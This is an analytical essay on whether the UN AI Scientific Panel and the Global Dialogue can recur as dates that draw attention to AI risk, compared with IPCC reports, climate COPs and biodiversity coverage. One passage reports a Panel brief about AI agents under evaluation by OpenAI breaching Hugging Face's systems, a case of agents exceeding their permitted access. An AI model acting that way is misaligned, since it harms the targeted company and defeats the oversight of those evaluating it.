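# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue as a Recurring Source of Attention to AI Risk

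## What the UN created, and what it would take to keep AI risk in view

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess research on AI for the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, created it by resolution in August 2025. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and elect two members as Panel Co-Chairs. The first are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require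 the Panel to report once a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and allow it to add thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single subject. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the Panel states the evidence and does not recommend policies. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which produces no negotiated text. For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as Dialogue Co-Chairs, who write a summary of the discussion. According to the UN, the Panel first presented its report at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

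Climate change has had a similar arrangement for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, and it announces the publication dates of its reports in advance. Parties to the UN climate convention also meet every year at a conference known as the COP. Journalists, campaigners and ministers can plan around the reports and the conferences. The question is whether the UN's newer Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue can likewise bring AI's risks back into public view at regular dates, including in years when nothing has gone visibly wrong.

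The General Assembly set up the Panel to promote scientific understanding and the Dialogue to discuss international cooperation, with attention to development goals and the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't. The UN calls the Panel an early-warning system, but mostly intends it to warn policymakers. Any effect on the wider public would be a by-product of either body's main work.

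### Why attention to a risk fades

Most discussions of this subject go back to the economist Anthony Downs (1972), who argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the American public rarely keeps its attention on any domestic problem for long, even a grave one that remains unsolved. Downs thought that public alarm mostly follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" and is only loosely related to changes in real conditions.

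In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition already exists and some experts or interest groups may be worried about it, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are often worse at this stage than when people start to care; Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. The second stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public, but people are also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon. In the third stage, people slowly realise that fixing it would take a lot of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit some people. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid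 thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering the second stage, and its novelty helps it attract attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

According to Downs, not every problem goes through this cycle, and those that do tend to share three features: most people do not suffer from the problem directly, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting, or has stopped being so. He was writing about American domestic politics, so applying the list to AI is an inference. The first two features seem to fit the more severe risks of AI reasonably well, since most people have not yet suffered from those risks, while many people use AI products and some companies profit from them. The third is harder to judge. Downs was thinking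 of riots on the nightly news, and an AI agent breaking into another company's systems has some of the same excitement, though a chapter on the limits of safety evaluations has very little.

Boredom is only part of the explanation, and perhaps the smaller part. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) argue that problems compete for scarce public attention. The media and other public arenas have a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place in them. On this account, interest in AI risk could collapse even if nobody had grown tired of it, because a war or a financial crisis had taken the space. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in the Washington Monthly on the aftermath of shootings, described the same pattern in news coverage, where an event sets off an avalanche of stories and then journalists move on unless new events keep drawing them back. A report with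 a fixed release date could help draw them back, since its publication is a new event of a sort, and one that an institution can arrange.

Downs also observed that the institutions and programmes governments set up while the public is alarmed almost always persist after attention has moved elsewhere. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the American "War on Poverty", which was still operating after poverty had faded as a central issue. A once-prominent problem can also regain public interest from time to time. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore get more attention and effort, on average, than problems nobody has discovered yet.

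Downs offered this as an impression, without figures. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of it by coding 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, counting each founding, replacement and abolition. In five policy areas, they found that such activity was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before it. That average is less reliable than it looks, because education is one of the five, and by their own counts it peaked in the 1970s, the last period in the data, which leaves no later period to compare. Housing, which is not among the five, peaked in the 1940s and shows no rise, with 17 per cent of its changes in the 1930s and 11, 21 and 17 per cent in the three decades after the peak. Defence fits the claim well, with 3 per cent before its wartime peak and 20, 7 and 9 per cent in the decades after. Institutions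 may therefore hold an issue above its old level in some fields and not in others, though reorganisations of government offices are an indirect sign of public concern.

The Panel and the Dialogue are institutions of the general type Downs described, but they do less than the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran programmes and so had staff and beneficiaries with a reason to defend it. The Panel writes a report, and the Dialogue holds a meeting. If they revive interest in AI risk, it will mostly be through what they publish and when.

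### Scheduled dates and sudden events

Research on how problems rise on the political agenda has mostly dealt with unplanned events. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience that gives a problem the push it needs. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure it. In his version, set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, harms a particular place or community or reveals the possibility of such harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland (2018) has since argued that Kingdon's original description was too broad, and that the literature took up only the part about sudden, unpredictable events.

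The release of a UN report has hardly any of these properties. Governments and journalists can know the date well in advance, and the release harms no one. A scientific assessment is closer to what Kingdon called indicators, the statistics and other measures that document changes in a problem. DeLeo and colleagues point out that indicators are often not enough to generate attention. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that a yearly report can do much on its own.

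Some evidence points the other way. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event either, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, but it still profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the national press. An event therefore does not have to be sudden to draw attention, although a pandemic that had killed more than two million people is a poor guide to the effect of a report. They also cite research in which policy change tended to follow accumulated experience of a problem rather than single events. A yearly cycle supplies repetition, but those studies concerned repeated experience of disasters, and reading about a risk each summer may not have the same effect.

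A scheduled date and a sudden event can also coincide, sometimes on purpose. The Panel's first thematic brief dealt with a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the Panel released the brief while world leaders were gathering for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, the September week in which heads of state and government speak. It is hard to say whether any given news story resulted from the drama of the breach or from the audience that High-Level Week provided.

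### A test for an attention calendar

An attention calendar is a series of dates, known in advance, that repeatedly brings an issue back into the news. Report releases and annual meetings are the usual entries. Plenty of organisations have the dates without the news, so the UN's cycle earns the name only if it meets four conditions:

1. Coverage rises above its baseline, the usual level for the period, around the scheduled date.
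2. The rise recurs in later cycles. A first report has the advantage of being the first, and one good July cannot show that there will be another.
3. The rise reaches general news outlets, beyond the technology press, policy newsletters and the UN's own channels.
4. The stories are about risk, and not only about the fact that a meeting took place or a report came out.

Two headlines from 1 July 2026, when the Panel released its preliminary report, show why the fourth condition is needed. The Express Tribune's headline on a Reuters story, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), warns of catastrophic risks, while Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) only announces the report. But further down, the Xinhua story also quotes Bengio on the possibility of catastrophic harm. A count of risk coverage would therefore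 be too low if it included only stories with risk in the headline, and too high if it included every story that mentions a danger somewhere.

For the first condition the simplest measure is a ratio. Take the mean number of stories per day in a window around the event, and divide it by the mean number per day in a quiet baseline window:

$$R = \frac{N_{event}/d_{event}}{N_{baseline}/d_{baseline}}$$

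Here *N* is the number of stories in a window and *d* is the window's length in days. A value of 1 means no change. Both windows should cover whole weeks, because newsrooms publish less at weekends.

As an invented example, suppose a newspaper database holds 560 stories about AI risk from 28 quiet days, or 20 a day, and 350 from the seven days around the release of a UN report, or 50 a day. Then *R* is 50/20, or 2.5. Now suppose that an AI system shut down a hospital network on the third day of that week, and that 180 of the 350 stories are about the shutdown. *R* is still 2.5. Without the accident there would have been 170 stories, or about 24 a day, and *R* would have been about 1.2, which an ordinary busy week might produce. Anyone who looked only at *R* would wrongly credit the UN with the coverage of the accident.

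*R* can also come out too low. If the accident falls in the baseline window and adds 280 stories there, the baseline rises to 30 a day and *R* drops from 2.5 to 1.7, although the report drew just as much coverage. If a war breaks out in the week of the release, the competition that Hilgartner and Bosk describe could push *R* down to 1 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Counting only stories that name the Panel is not a good way around these problems, because it leaves almost no baseline. With one such story in the 28-day baseline and 35 in the week of the release (invented numbers again), *R* would be 140, which reflects little more than journalists mentioning the Panel when it publishes something. Stories that name the Panel are more useful for estimating how much of a rise in AI-risk coverage is plausibly due to the Panel.

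The overlap is partly by design, because the General Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue alongside existing UN conferences. The AI for Good Global Summit, a much broader AI event in the same Geneva venue, opened on the Dialogue's second day and ran from 7 to 10 July 2026, according to the UN's dates. A simple count of AI stories from that week would include coverage of both events.

### Coverage, searches, speeches and policy

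Regularly scheduled events might affect more than media coverage. *Media coverage* is what journalists publish. *Public searching* is what people look up for themselves, which search-engine data roughly measure. *Elite attention* means leaders' speeches and the items on official agendas. *Policy action* means laws, budgets, rules and changes to public bodies. A rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the others, which is why DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries separately.

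Of these, policy is the least likely to change when attention rises. School shootings in the United States dominate the political agenda but seldom change the law, partly because the opposing sides flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Peters and Hogwood found that reorganisation of the US government peaked with public concern or just after it, so the two are somewhat connected. But they also warn that an agency can change its structure and keep administering the same policies.

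Elite attention is the easiest kind for the UN's cycle to produce and the easiest to overrate. More than 60 ministers came to the first Dialogue, but ministers are expected to talk about AI governance at a meeting on that subject. A leader who raises AI risk at a summit on another subject, or a parliament that calls a hearing because of the Panel's report, would be better evidence. Policy action has to come from elsewhere, since the Panel may not recommend policies and the Dialogue does not negotiate them. A national regulator might use a Panel report months after its release, when newspapers have stopped covering it, and a count of stories from the week of publication would miss that.

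## What reports and conferences did for climate coverage, 1988 to 2026

The IPCC publishes a full assessment of climate research every six or seven years. The COP has met every year since 1995 except 2020, when the pandemic forced a postponement. Researchers' counts of news stories show that the conferences raise coverage fairly dependably and the reports less so. Neither has kept climate coverage from falling steeply since 2021.

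### How the IPCC times its reports

Volunteer scientists write an IPCC assessment in three working groups. The first covers the physical science, the second impacts and adaptation, and the third mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Experts and governments review the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then go through each group's Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects, with the authors present to reject wording that the full report does not support. A synthesis report follows. The IPCC has finished six assessments, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023.

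A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily disown it, so journalists can treat the summary as close to common ground. But the need for consensus also lets a few governments delay the work, as they are now doing with the schedule for the seventh assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026), governments have met six times in a row without agreeing when the assessment's three main reports should appear, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. The IPCC has published no assessment report since March 2023, when it released the synthesis report of its sixth assessment.

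They are arguing about the "global stocktake", a formal check of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends at COP33 in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports out in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports their argument that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more countries take part. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables still under consideration after the Addis Ababa meeting. Two would finish all three reports in 2028, one in September and one in October, and the slowest would finish in July 2029. Under all four, the first report would come out in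 April 2028 or later, so at least five years will separate the last synthesis report from the next main report, with five COPs in between. A special report on cities, planned for 2027, may partly fill the gap.

For some weeks the IPCC also had no budget for 2027. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, did not settle the timetable either, and AFP's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026) reports that hundreds of scientists warned there was no time to lose. On 4 December governments agreed on the 2027 budget but put off the timetable decision until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work will go on under very difficult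 conditions. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026, a deadline that will pass before the Singapore meeting.

The Panel is less exposed than the IPCC to a quarrel over dates, because the General Assembly's resolution already requires a report every year. The IPCC's quarrel over money is a closer parallel. The IPCC is 38 years old and has far more governments committed to it than the Panel, yet it came within a month of having no budget.

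### Newspapers in 27 countries

The broadest count of climate coverage is *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, 2013), which searched 37 leading newspapers in 27 countries, including Germany, India, Yemen and Papua New Guinea, for articles from 1996 to 2010 that mentioned climate change, even in passing. Native speakers developed and checked the search terms in eight languages. After removing duplicates and irrelevant hits, the researchers had 152,125 articles. They divided each newspaper's monthly count by the total number of articles it printed that month, so that newspapers of different sizes could be compared.

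Climate change appeared in an average of 0.62 per cent of articles between 1997 and 2009. Coverage varied widely and tended to peak during COPs. The clearest example was Copenhagen in 2009, which coincided with one of the highest peaks in the data, possibly the highest. The conferences in Kyoto, The Hague and Bonn, and Bali had similar effects across countries. Coverage also peaked after the IPCC published assessments.

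For the 2007 Bali conference, the study gives figures similar to the ratio *R*, with the six months before and after the conference as the baseline. Coverage was 3.2 times the baseline in Indonesian newspapers and, on average, 1.4 times the baseline in the other countries. A study that looked only at the host's newspapers would therefore have badly overstated the conference's effect on world attention. Counting only Swiss newspapers after a Dialogue session in Geneva could lead to the same mistake.

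By 1996 the IPCC had completed two assessments and the COPs had begun, so the calendar of reports and conferences was in place. Yet for the rest of the 1990s climate change took up around 0.2 per cent of articles or less in most countries. Coverage jumped in late 2006 and early 2007 and stayed up until the end of 2009. In most of the countries, coverage in the second half of the 2000s was four to eight times what it had been in 1997 to 2000, though it was 10.5 times as high in Australia and only 2.9 times as high in India. Schmidt and colleagues connect the jump with the IPCC's fourth assessment, which was part of the calendar, and with two works that were not, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and Nicholas Stern's study of the economics of climate change for the British government.

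Perhaps scheduled dates attract little coverage until something else has made the subject important, and then give journalists regular occasions to return to it. If so, weak coverage in the first two or three years of the UN's AI cycle would not show that the cycle is useless. The comparison with climate coverage in the 1990s is loose, though, because newspapers were already covering AI heavily when the Panel was created.

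Coverage also depended on what a country stood to lose. In countries with emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound only industrialised states, climate change accounted for 0.91 per cent of articles between 2001 and 2009, against 0.62 per cent in countries without them. These obligations had led to domestic arguments over who would pay. The Dialogue creates no obligations, so it cannot start such domestic arguments, though national AI laws might.

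### Conferences against reports

A peak in coverage can have several possible causes. Early 2007 had an IPCC report, a famous film and a good deal of political activity, and a chart alone cannot show which of them raised coverage. Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2013) tried to separate such causes in *What drives media attention for climate change?*. They calculated the monthly share of articles about climate change from 1996 to 2010 in two leading newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India. They then used time series regression to estimate how much factors such as weather, scientific publications and political events each added to coverage, while allowing for the other factors and for the tendency of one month to resemble the last.

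UN climate conferences raised coverage in all three countries, while extreme weather affected it only in Germany. *Climate Change Coverage* (Schmidt, Schäfer and Ivanova, 2013), written for the European Journalism Observatory, adds that IPCC reports also made a difference only in Germany. It concludes that politics drives climate news, rather than the weather or climate research.

That conclusion would be discouraging for the Panel, whose main product is a scientific report, if it carried over to AI unchanged. There are two reasons to discount it a little. The first is that there were few IPCC reports to study. Between 1996 and 2010 there were fifteen numbered COPs, but the IPCC completed only two assessments, in 2001 and 2007. Even with several releases per assessment, that is little data for estimating an effect, which may be why none was found in Australia and India.

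The other reason is the use of monthly figures. If daily coverage triples during an event and is otherwise flat, a two-week COP will double the total for a 28-day month, because 14 days at three times the usual level plus 14 ordinary days equal 56 ordinary days of coverage. A report that stays in the news for three days will raise the total by only about 21 per cent, which can easily be lost in the ordinary variation between months, even though the report was as prominent as the COP while it was in the news. Monthly data are a fairly good guide to which event produced more coverage altogether, but a much poorer guide to whether people noticed a report on the day it came out.

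Still, a report is new for one day, while a conference produces fresh developments for two weeks. The IPCC gets some of the same benefit from publishing in instalments, but with diminishing returns. *Dominant frames in legacy and social media coverage of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (O'Neill et al., 2015) examined British and American newspapers and broadcasts as well as Twitter. The third working group's report, on how to cut emissions, came out in April 2014, two weeks after the second, and received far less coverage than the first two. Stories about the second report often dealt with disasters or security, while the first, on physical science, drew political fights over how certain the science was. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that both the three-part sequence and the supply of accessible stories and pictures shaped the coverage.

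The Panel's thematic briefs give journalists more occasions to write about AI, but a brief that comes soon after another report, on a subject with no obvious pictures, may get little coverage, as the third report did. The details of the climate case may not carry over, because British and American coverage of climate science in 2014 was unusually combative.

The sixth assessment had mixed luck with its release dates. Its first report appeared on 9 August 2021, during a summer of fires and floods. Its second appeared on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and competed with the war for coverage. A date known months ahead helps with planning, but an institution cannot easily move it if a bigger story breaks.

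Coverage of a report can also include arguments against acting on it. Painter and colleagues (2023), in *Climate delay discourses present in global mainstream television coverage of the IPCC's 2021 report*, studied television in five countries and found arguments for delaying climate action in mainstream coverage of the August 2021 release. More stories can therefore mean more reasons for doing nothing. A similar count for AI would have to record who was speaking in the stories about risk, as well as the number of stories.

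### From Baku to Antalya

The main source for recent years is the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder with figures going back to 2004. It compiles its counts from existing news archives (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) and covers 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries.

Worldwide newspaper coverage of climate change was 24 per cent higher in November 2024, the month of COP29 in Baku, than in October, according to MeCCO's *Get ahead of the game* (2024). MeCCO's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025) reports a 23 per cent rise from October to November 2025, the month of COP30 in Belém, Brazil. The two rises are almost identical, as one would expect if the annual conferences regularly draw attention to the subject, but coverage in November 2025 was 24 per cent lower than in November 2024.

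If the number of climate stories in October 2024 is set at 100, the figure is 124 for November 2024, the month of COP29, about 77 for October 2025, and about 94 for November 2025, the month of COP30. The month of COP30 therefore had fewer climate stories than the ordinary month before COP29. Coverage rose by a similar percentage in both conference months, but the 2025 rise started from a baseline almost a quarter lower.

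COP29 also looks weaker when compared with the previous November. Coverage in November 2024 was only 10 per cent higher than in November 2023, which included just one day of COP28 because the Dubai conference opened on 30 November. The run-up to Dubai will have produced some stories, and the general level of coverage may have changed between the two years, but the increase is still small.

The change in coverage for COP30 varied widely by region. As in Bali, the host region gained the most, with coverage rising by 48 per cent in Latin America. It rose by 43 per cent in Oceania and by 25 per cent in the European Union, but by only 9 per cent in North America. It fell by 9 per cent in Africa and by 42 per cent in the Middle East. No American television network sent reporters to Belém, according to Covering Climate Now's *COP30 Moves Ahead Without the US*.

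*Jamais la radio et la télévision n’ont aussi peu parlé d’environnement* (Torrente, 2026) compares news programmes on ten French television channels and eight radio stations during the last four COPs. Torrente writes for QuotaClimat, which campaigns for more environmental coverage and so has an interest in alarming numbers, though the data come from a standing media observatory. The environment took up 4.7 per cent of airtime during COP31, down from 7.6 per cent during COP28 three years before, and sixteen of the eighteen broadcasters gave it less time. The rise in coverage that each conference produced has also shrunk, as the table shows.

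| Conference | What was counted | Baseline | Coverage relative to baseline (1 = no change) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali, 2007 | Indonesian newspapers | six months before and after | 3.2 | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Bali, 2007 | newspapers in the other countries studied | six months before and after | 1.4 | Schmidt and colleagues |
| COP29, 2024 | newspapers worldwide, November | October | 1.24 | MeCCO |
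| COP30, 2025 | newspapers worldwide, November | October | 1.23 | MeCCO |
| COP28, 2023 | environment on French TV and radio | usual level | 1.45 | Torrente |
| COP29, 2024 | environment on French TV and radio | usual level | 1.71 | Torrente |
| COP30, 2025 | environment on French TV and radio | usual level | 1.35 | Torrente |
| COP31, 2026 | environment on French TV and radio | usual level | 1.13 | Torrente |

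These numbers can't be compared directly because the sources use different baselines, and the choice of baseline matters a lot. A rise of 13 per cent to a share of 4.7 per cent implies that the usual share was about 4.2 per cent. In the week before COP31, however, the share was only 2.6 per cent, the second-lowest weekly figure since the start of 2025. Compared with that week, coverage during the conference rose by about 80 per cent. The 13 per cent figure seems fairer, because the week before was unusually low.

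The French data also suggest that coverage of the IPCC can grow without more coverage of risk. Mentions of the IPCC were twice as common during COP31 as during COP29, presumably in part because governments were quarrelling over its timetable. Stories about that procedural dispute would not meet the requirement that coverage be about risk. The temporary overshoot of 1.5°C of warming, a much more serious matter, came up in 2.2 per cent of the segments about the conference, down from 17.7 per cent a year earlier.

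The longer trend is downward, even though a COP took place every year. Worldwide coverage in 2025 was 14 per cent below 2024 and 38 per cent below the peak year of 2021, according to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming*. MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports that coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was another 25 per cent below the same months of 2025. If the rest of the year shows the same drop, coverage in 2026 will be less than half the 2021 level.

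Part of the fall may come from MeCCO's search terms, "climate change" and "global warming". The media researcher James Painter, quoted in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, points out that many British articles now deal with the "Net Zero" target without using either phrase. That could explain some of the decline in Britain, but probably not a fall of this size worldwide. Painter also thinks that British coverage really has dropped, because little is happening that counts as news. Even so, 2025 had the tenth-highest coverage of the 22 years in the series. This fits Downs's idea that attention to a once-prominent issue does not fall all the way back to its earlier level. It is hard to say whether the COPs keep coverage up, because there is no way to measure what it would have been without them.

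### What makes a COP news

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that COPs attract coverage because the stakes are high, prominent politicians are involved, and campaign groups concentrate much of their effort on the weeks of the conference.

A COP has a scheduled last day, and all parties have to agree before a deal can pass. As that day approaches, journalists increasingly cover disagreements as a question of whether the talks will fail. The talks in Belém ran over time as countries argued about fossil fuels. Around 80 countries demanded a concrete plan to move away from them, while oil producers such as Saudi Arabia insisted that the text not single out their main export. A journalist could explain this to a reader who knew nothing about climate policy, because the two sides wanted opposite things and one of them would lose.

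At climate conferences, leaders give reporters quotations and campaigners give them pictures. At the opening in Belém, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told heads of state from more than 30 countries that the failure to limit warming to 1.5°C was a "moral failure and deadly negligence", a phrase newspapers quickly printed. A group of protesters broke into the venue carrying signs that said the forests were not for sale. Later, a fire burned a hole in the sheeting over the site and closed it for at least six hours, and reporters who were already there could cover it at once.

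Reporters who have travelled to a conference also need something to file every day, even when the negotiators achieve nothing, and other organisations time their publications to suit. The UN's yearly report on the gap between countries' promises and their emissions came out shortly before COP30, as did World Meteorological Organization figures showing that 2025 would be the second or third warmest year on record. MeCCO found that stories about the negotiations included such reports. A dry scientific document may therefore get more coverage when it is released around a conference than on its own. The UN's plan to have the Panel present its report at the Dialogue follows the same logic.

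Ministers attend the Dialogue, and campaigners and travelling reporters can too. But it has no text to negotiate, so it lacks the deadline and the fight over commitments that gave Belém much of its drama. Judging by the climate evidence, this is a serious handicap, perhaps the most serious.

COP31, however, suggests that conflict alone does not guarantee heavy coverage. It had more conflict than most COPs, but French broadcasters gave it less airtime than any of the three before it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, describe how the European Union threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and how the talks closed two days late without the main political decision. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, calls it the longest UN climate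 conference in history. French broadcasters did notice the conflict, since fossil fuels came up in 60 per cent of their segments about the conference, up from 37 per cent during COP30, but the number of segments that mentioned the COP at all fell by 54 per cent.

Perhaps the format has lost its news value after thirty-one conferences, or perhaps French newsrooms were busy with other stories, with a presidential election coming in 2027. Evidence from one country's broadcasters isn't enough to tell which. But an argument over a text seems to increase coverage mainly when editors already think the subject deserves the space.

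### What Paris did to the German public

All of this evidence concerns what journalists publish. In *The appeasement effect of a United Nations climate summit on the German public*, Brüggemann and colleagues (2017) studied what audiences took from the coverage. They surveyed the same 1,121 people in Germany online before, during and after the 2015 Paris summit. Paris was about as prominent as a COP gets. Some 150 heads of state and government attended, and it produced the Paris Agreement.

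The respondents came across the news and learned a few basic facts about the conference, but they still lacked basic background knowledge of climate policy. Their trust in global climate policy rose slightly, but they became less inclined to support a leading role for Germany and no more likely to do anything about the climate themselves. Brüggemann and colleagues call this a modest appeasing effect, rather than a mobilising one. A plausible explanation is that people saw world leaders dealing with the problem on television and concluded that they could leave it to the leaders.

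The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the news of the summit, and finding one in Germany that December would have been impossible. Other events of those months could also have changed opinion, especially the terrorist attacks in Paris and the arrival of large numbers of refugees. The changes in opinion were also small.

The study is mostly a reason not to treat coverage of AI risk as the goal. News of ministers meeting in Geneva to discuss AI's dangers might reassure people that somebody is in charge, even though the Dialogue decides nothing. Or it might not, because Paris produced an agreement that looked like a solution and the Dialogue has nothing comparable. Evidence from one summit and one country can't show which is more likely. A survey like Brüggemann's before and after a Dialogue would be cheap and more informative about the public than another count of headlines.

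### Biodiversity has the same institutions

The loss of species and ecosystems is a useful comparison because its institutions are very similar to those for climate change. The UN's biodiversity convention has its own COPs, now held every two years. Since 2012 there has also been an intergovernmental scientific panel, IPBES, which people often call the IPCC for nature. If a panel and a conference were enough to keep a problem in the news, biodiversity should have received nearly as much coverage as climate change.

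*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux et al., 2018) compared press articles, scientific papers and research funding on climate change and biodiversity in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom from 1991 to 2016. Climate change received up to eight times as much press coverage as biodiversity, and the difference in the number of scientific papers was too small to explain the gap. Climate coverage often rose around particular events. The study found no such connection for biodiversity, although it also had scheduled conferences.

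For nearly the whole period the study covers, biodiversity had UN conferences but no reports from a scientific panel. IPBES published its first assessment, on pollinators, in 2016, and its large global assessment only in 2019. The study is good evidence that a regular UN conference can take place without much press coverage, but it provides very little evidence about whether a report would have helped.

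Biodiversity COPs negotiate texts and have deadlines and disagreements about money, but they have mostly lacked heads of government and a single number, like 1.5°C, that a newspaper can put in a headline. AI risk has no such number either, but it has famous companies, frequent incidents and an audience that uses the products every day, so it would be surprising if AI received as little coverage as biodiversity did. Most of that coverage would exist without the UN, though, and it might not cluster around the UN's dates.

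## From the first proposals to the UN resolution, 2023 to August 2025

The 2023 proposals for an "IPCC for AI" were mostly meant to inform governments. Some also mentioned the public, but none of the best-known ones treated regular reports as a way to bring AI risk back into the news. When governments negotiated the details in 2025, they dropped several features that would have made the Panel and the Dialogue easier to notice, though nothing suggests they did so because of news coverage.

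### What the early proposals were for

The idea was already several years old by then, according to the magazine Noema. In May 2023, three researchers connected with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for an intergovernmental panel on digital technology in general. The Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms of digital tech* (2023) summarises their argument that a panel could find out where companies disclose too little, encourage research and push regulators to demand more openness. In July, the Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics institute in New York, published a proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would help governments design laws, as the IPCC does for climate policy, but would have to work far faster. Both proposals were aimed mainly at officials and researchers.

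*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), published the same month, gave more attention to the public. It proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks of the most capable systems. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues expected the commission to increase public awareness and understanding of AI, as well as to advise policymakers. Yoshua Bengio, now one of the two Panel Co-Chairs, was one of the paper's eleven authors.

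Public awareness was a side benefit in their argument, however. Their main reason for a commission was that experts disagreed about how serious the risks were, and that some dangers might call for international action before they materialised. Ho and colleagues also doubted that a commission would work. A recent IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess. A commission with members from every region might gain legitimacy but find it harder to agree on anything. They thought that smaller, less formal advisory panels might better suit such a fast-moving technology.

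Three months later, an article in the *Financial Times* brought the idea to a wider readership. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023), writing with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that lawmakers did not understand what AI was or how fast it was developing. The article mentioned the public's need to understand AI only in brackets. They wanted regular assessments and early warnings, and thought a body that did no research of its own and proposed no policies would be cheap and impartial.

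Eight days after that, they and five others, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published a fuller plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). It described a panel that would inform "policymakers and the public" about AI safety and security only, leaving every other question about AI to other organisations. The UN Panel has to cover opportunities and impacts too, so its annual report can produce headlines about medicine or jobs in a year when the Panel's members are mainly worried about loss of control. The 2023 plan was probably the better design for the narrow purpose of keeping attention on risk.

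Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023. At the end of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that like-minded governments had agreed on an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The comparison with climate science gave the panel some prestige, but it also drew opposition from some existing critics of the IPCC. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* called the plan the revival of a bad idea and described the IPCC's own reports as "supposedly authoritative".

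### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI for twelve months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts and a separate policy dialogue among governments, companies and civil society.

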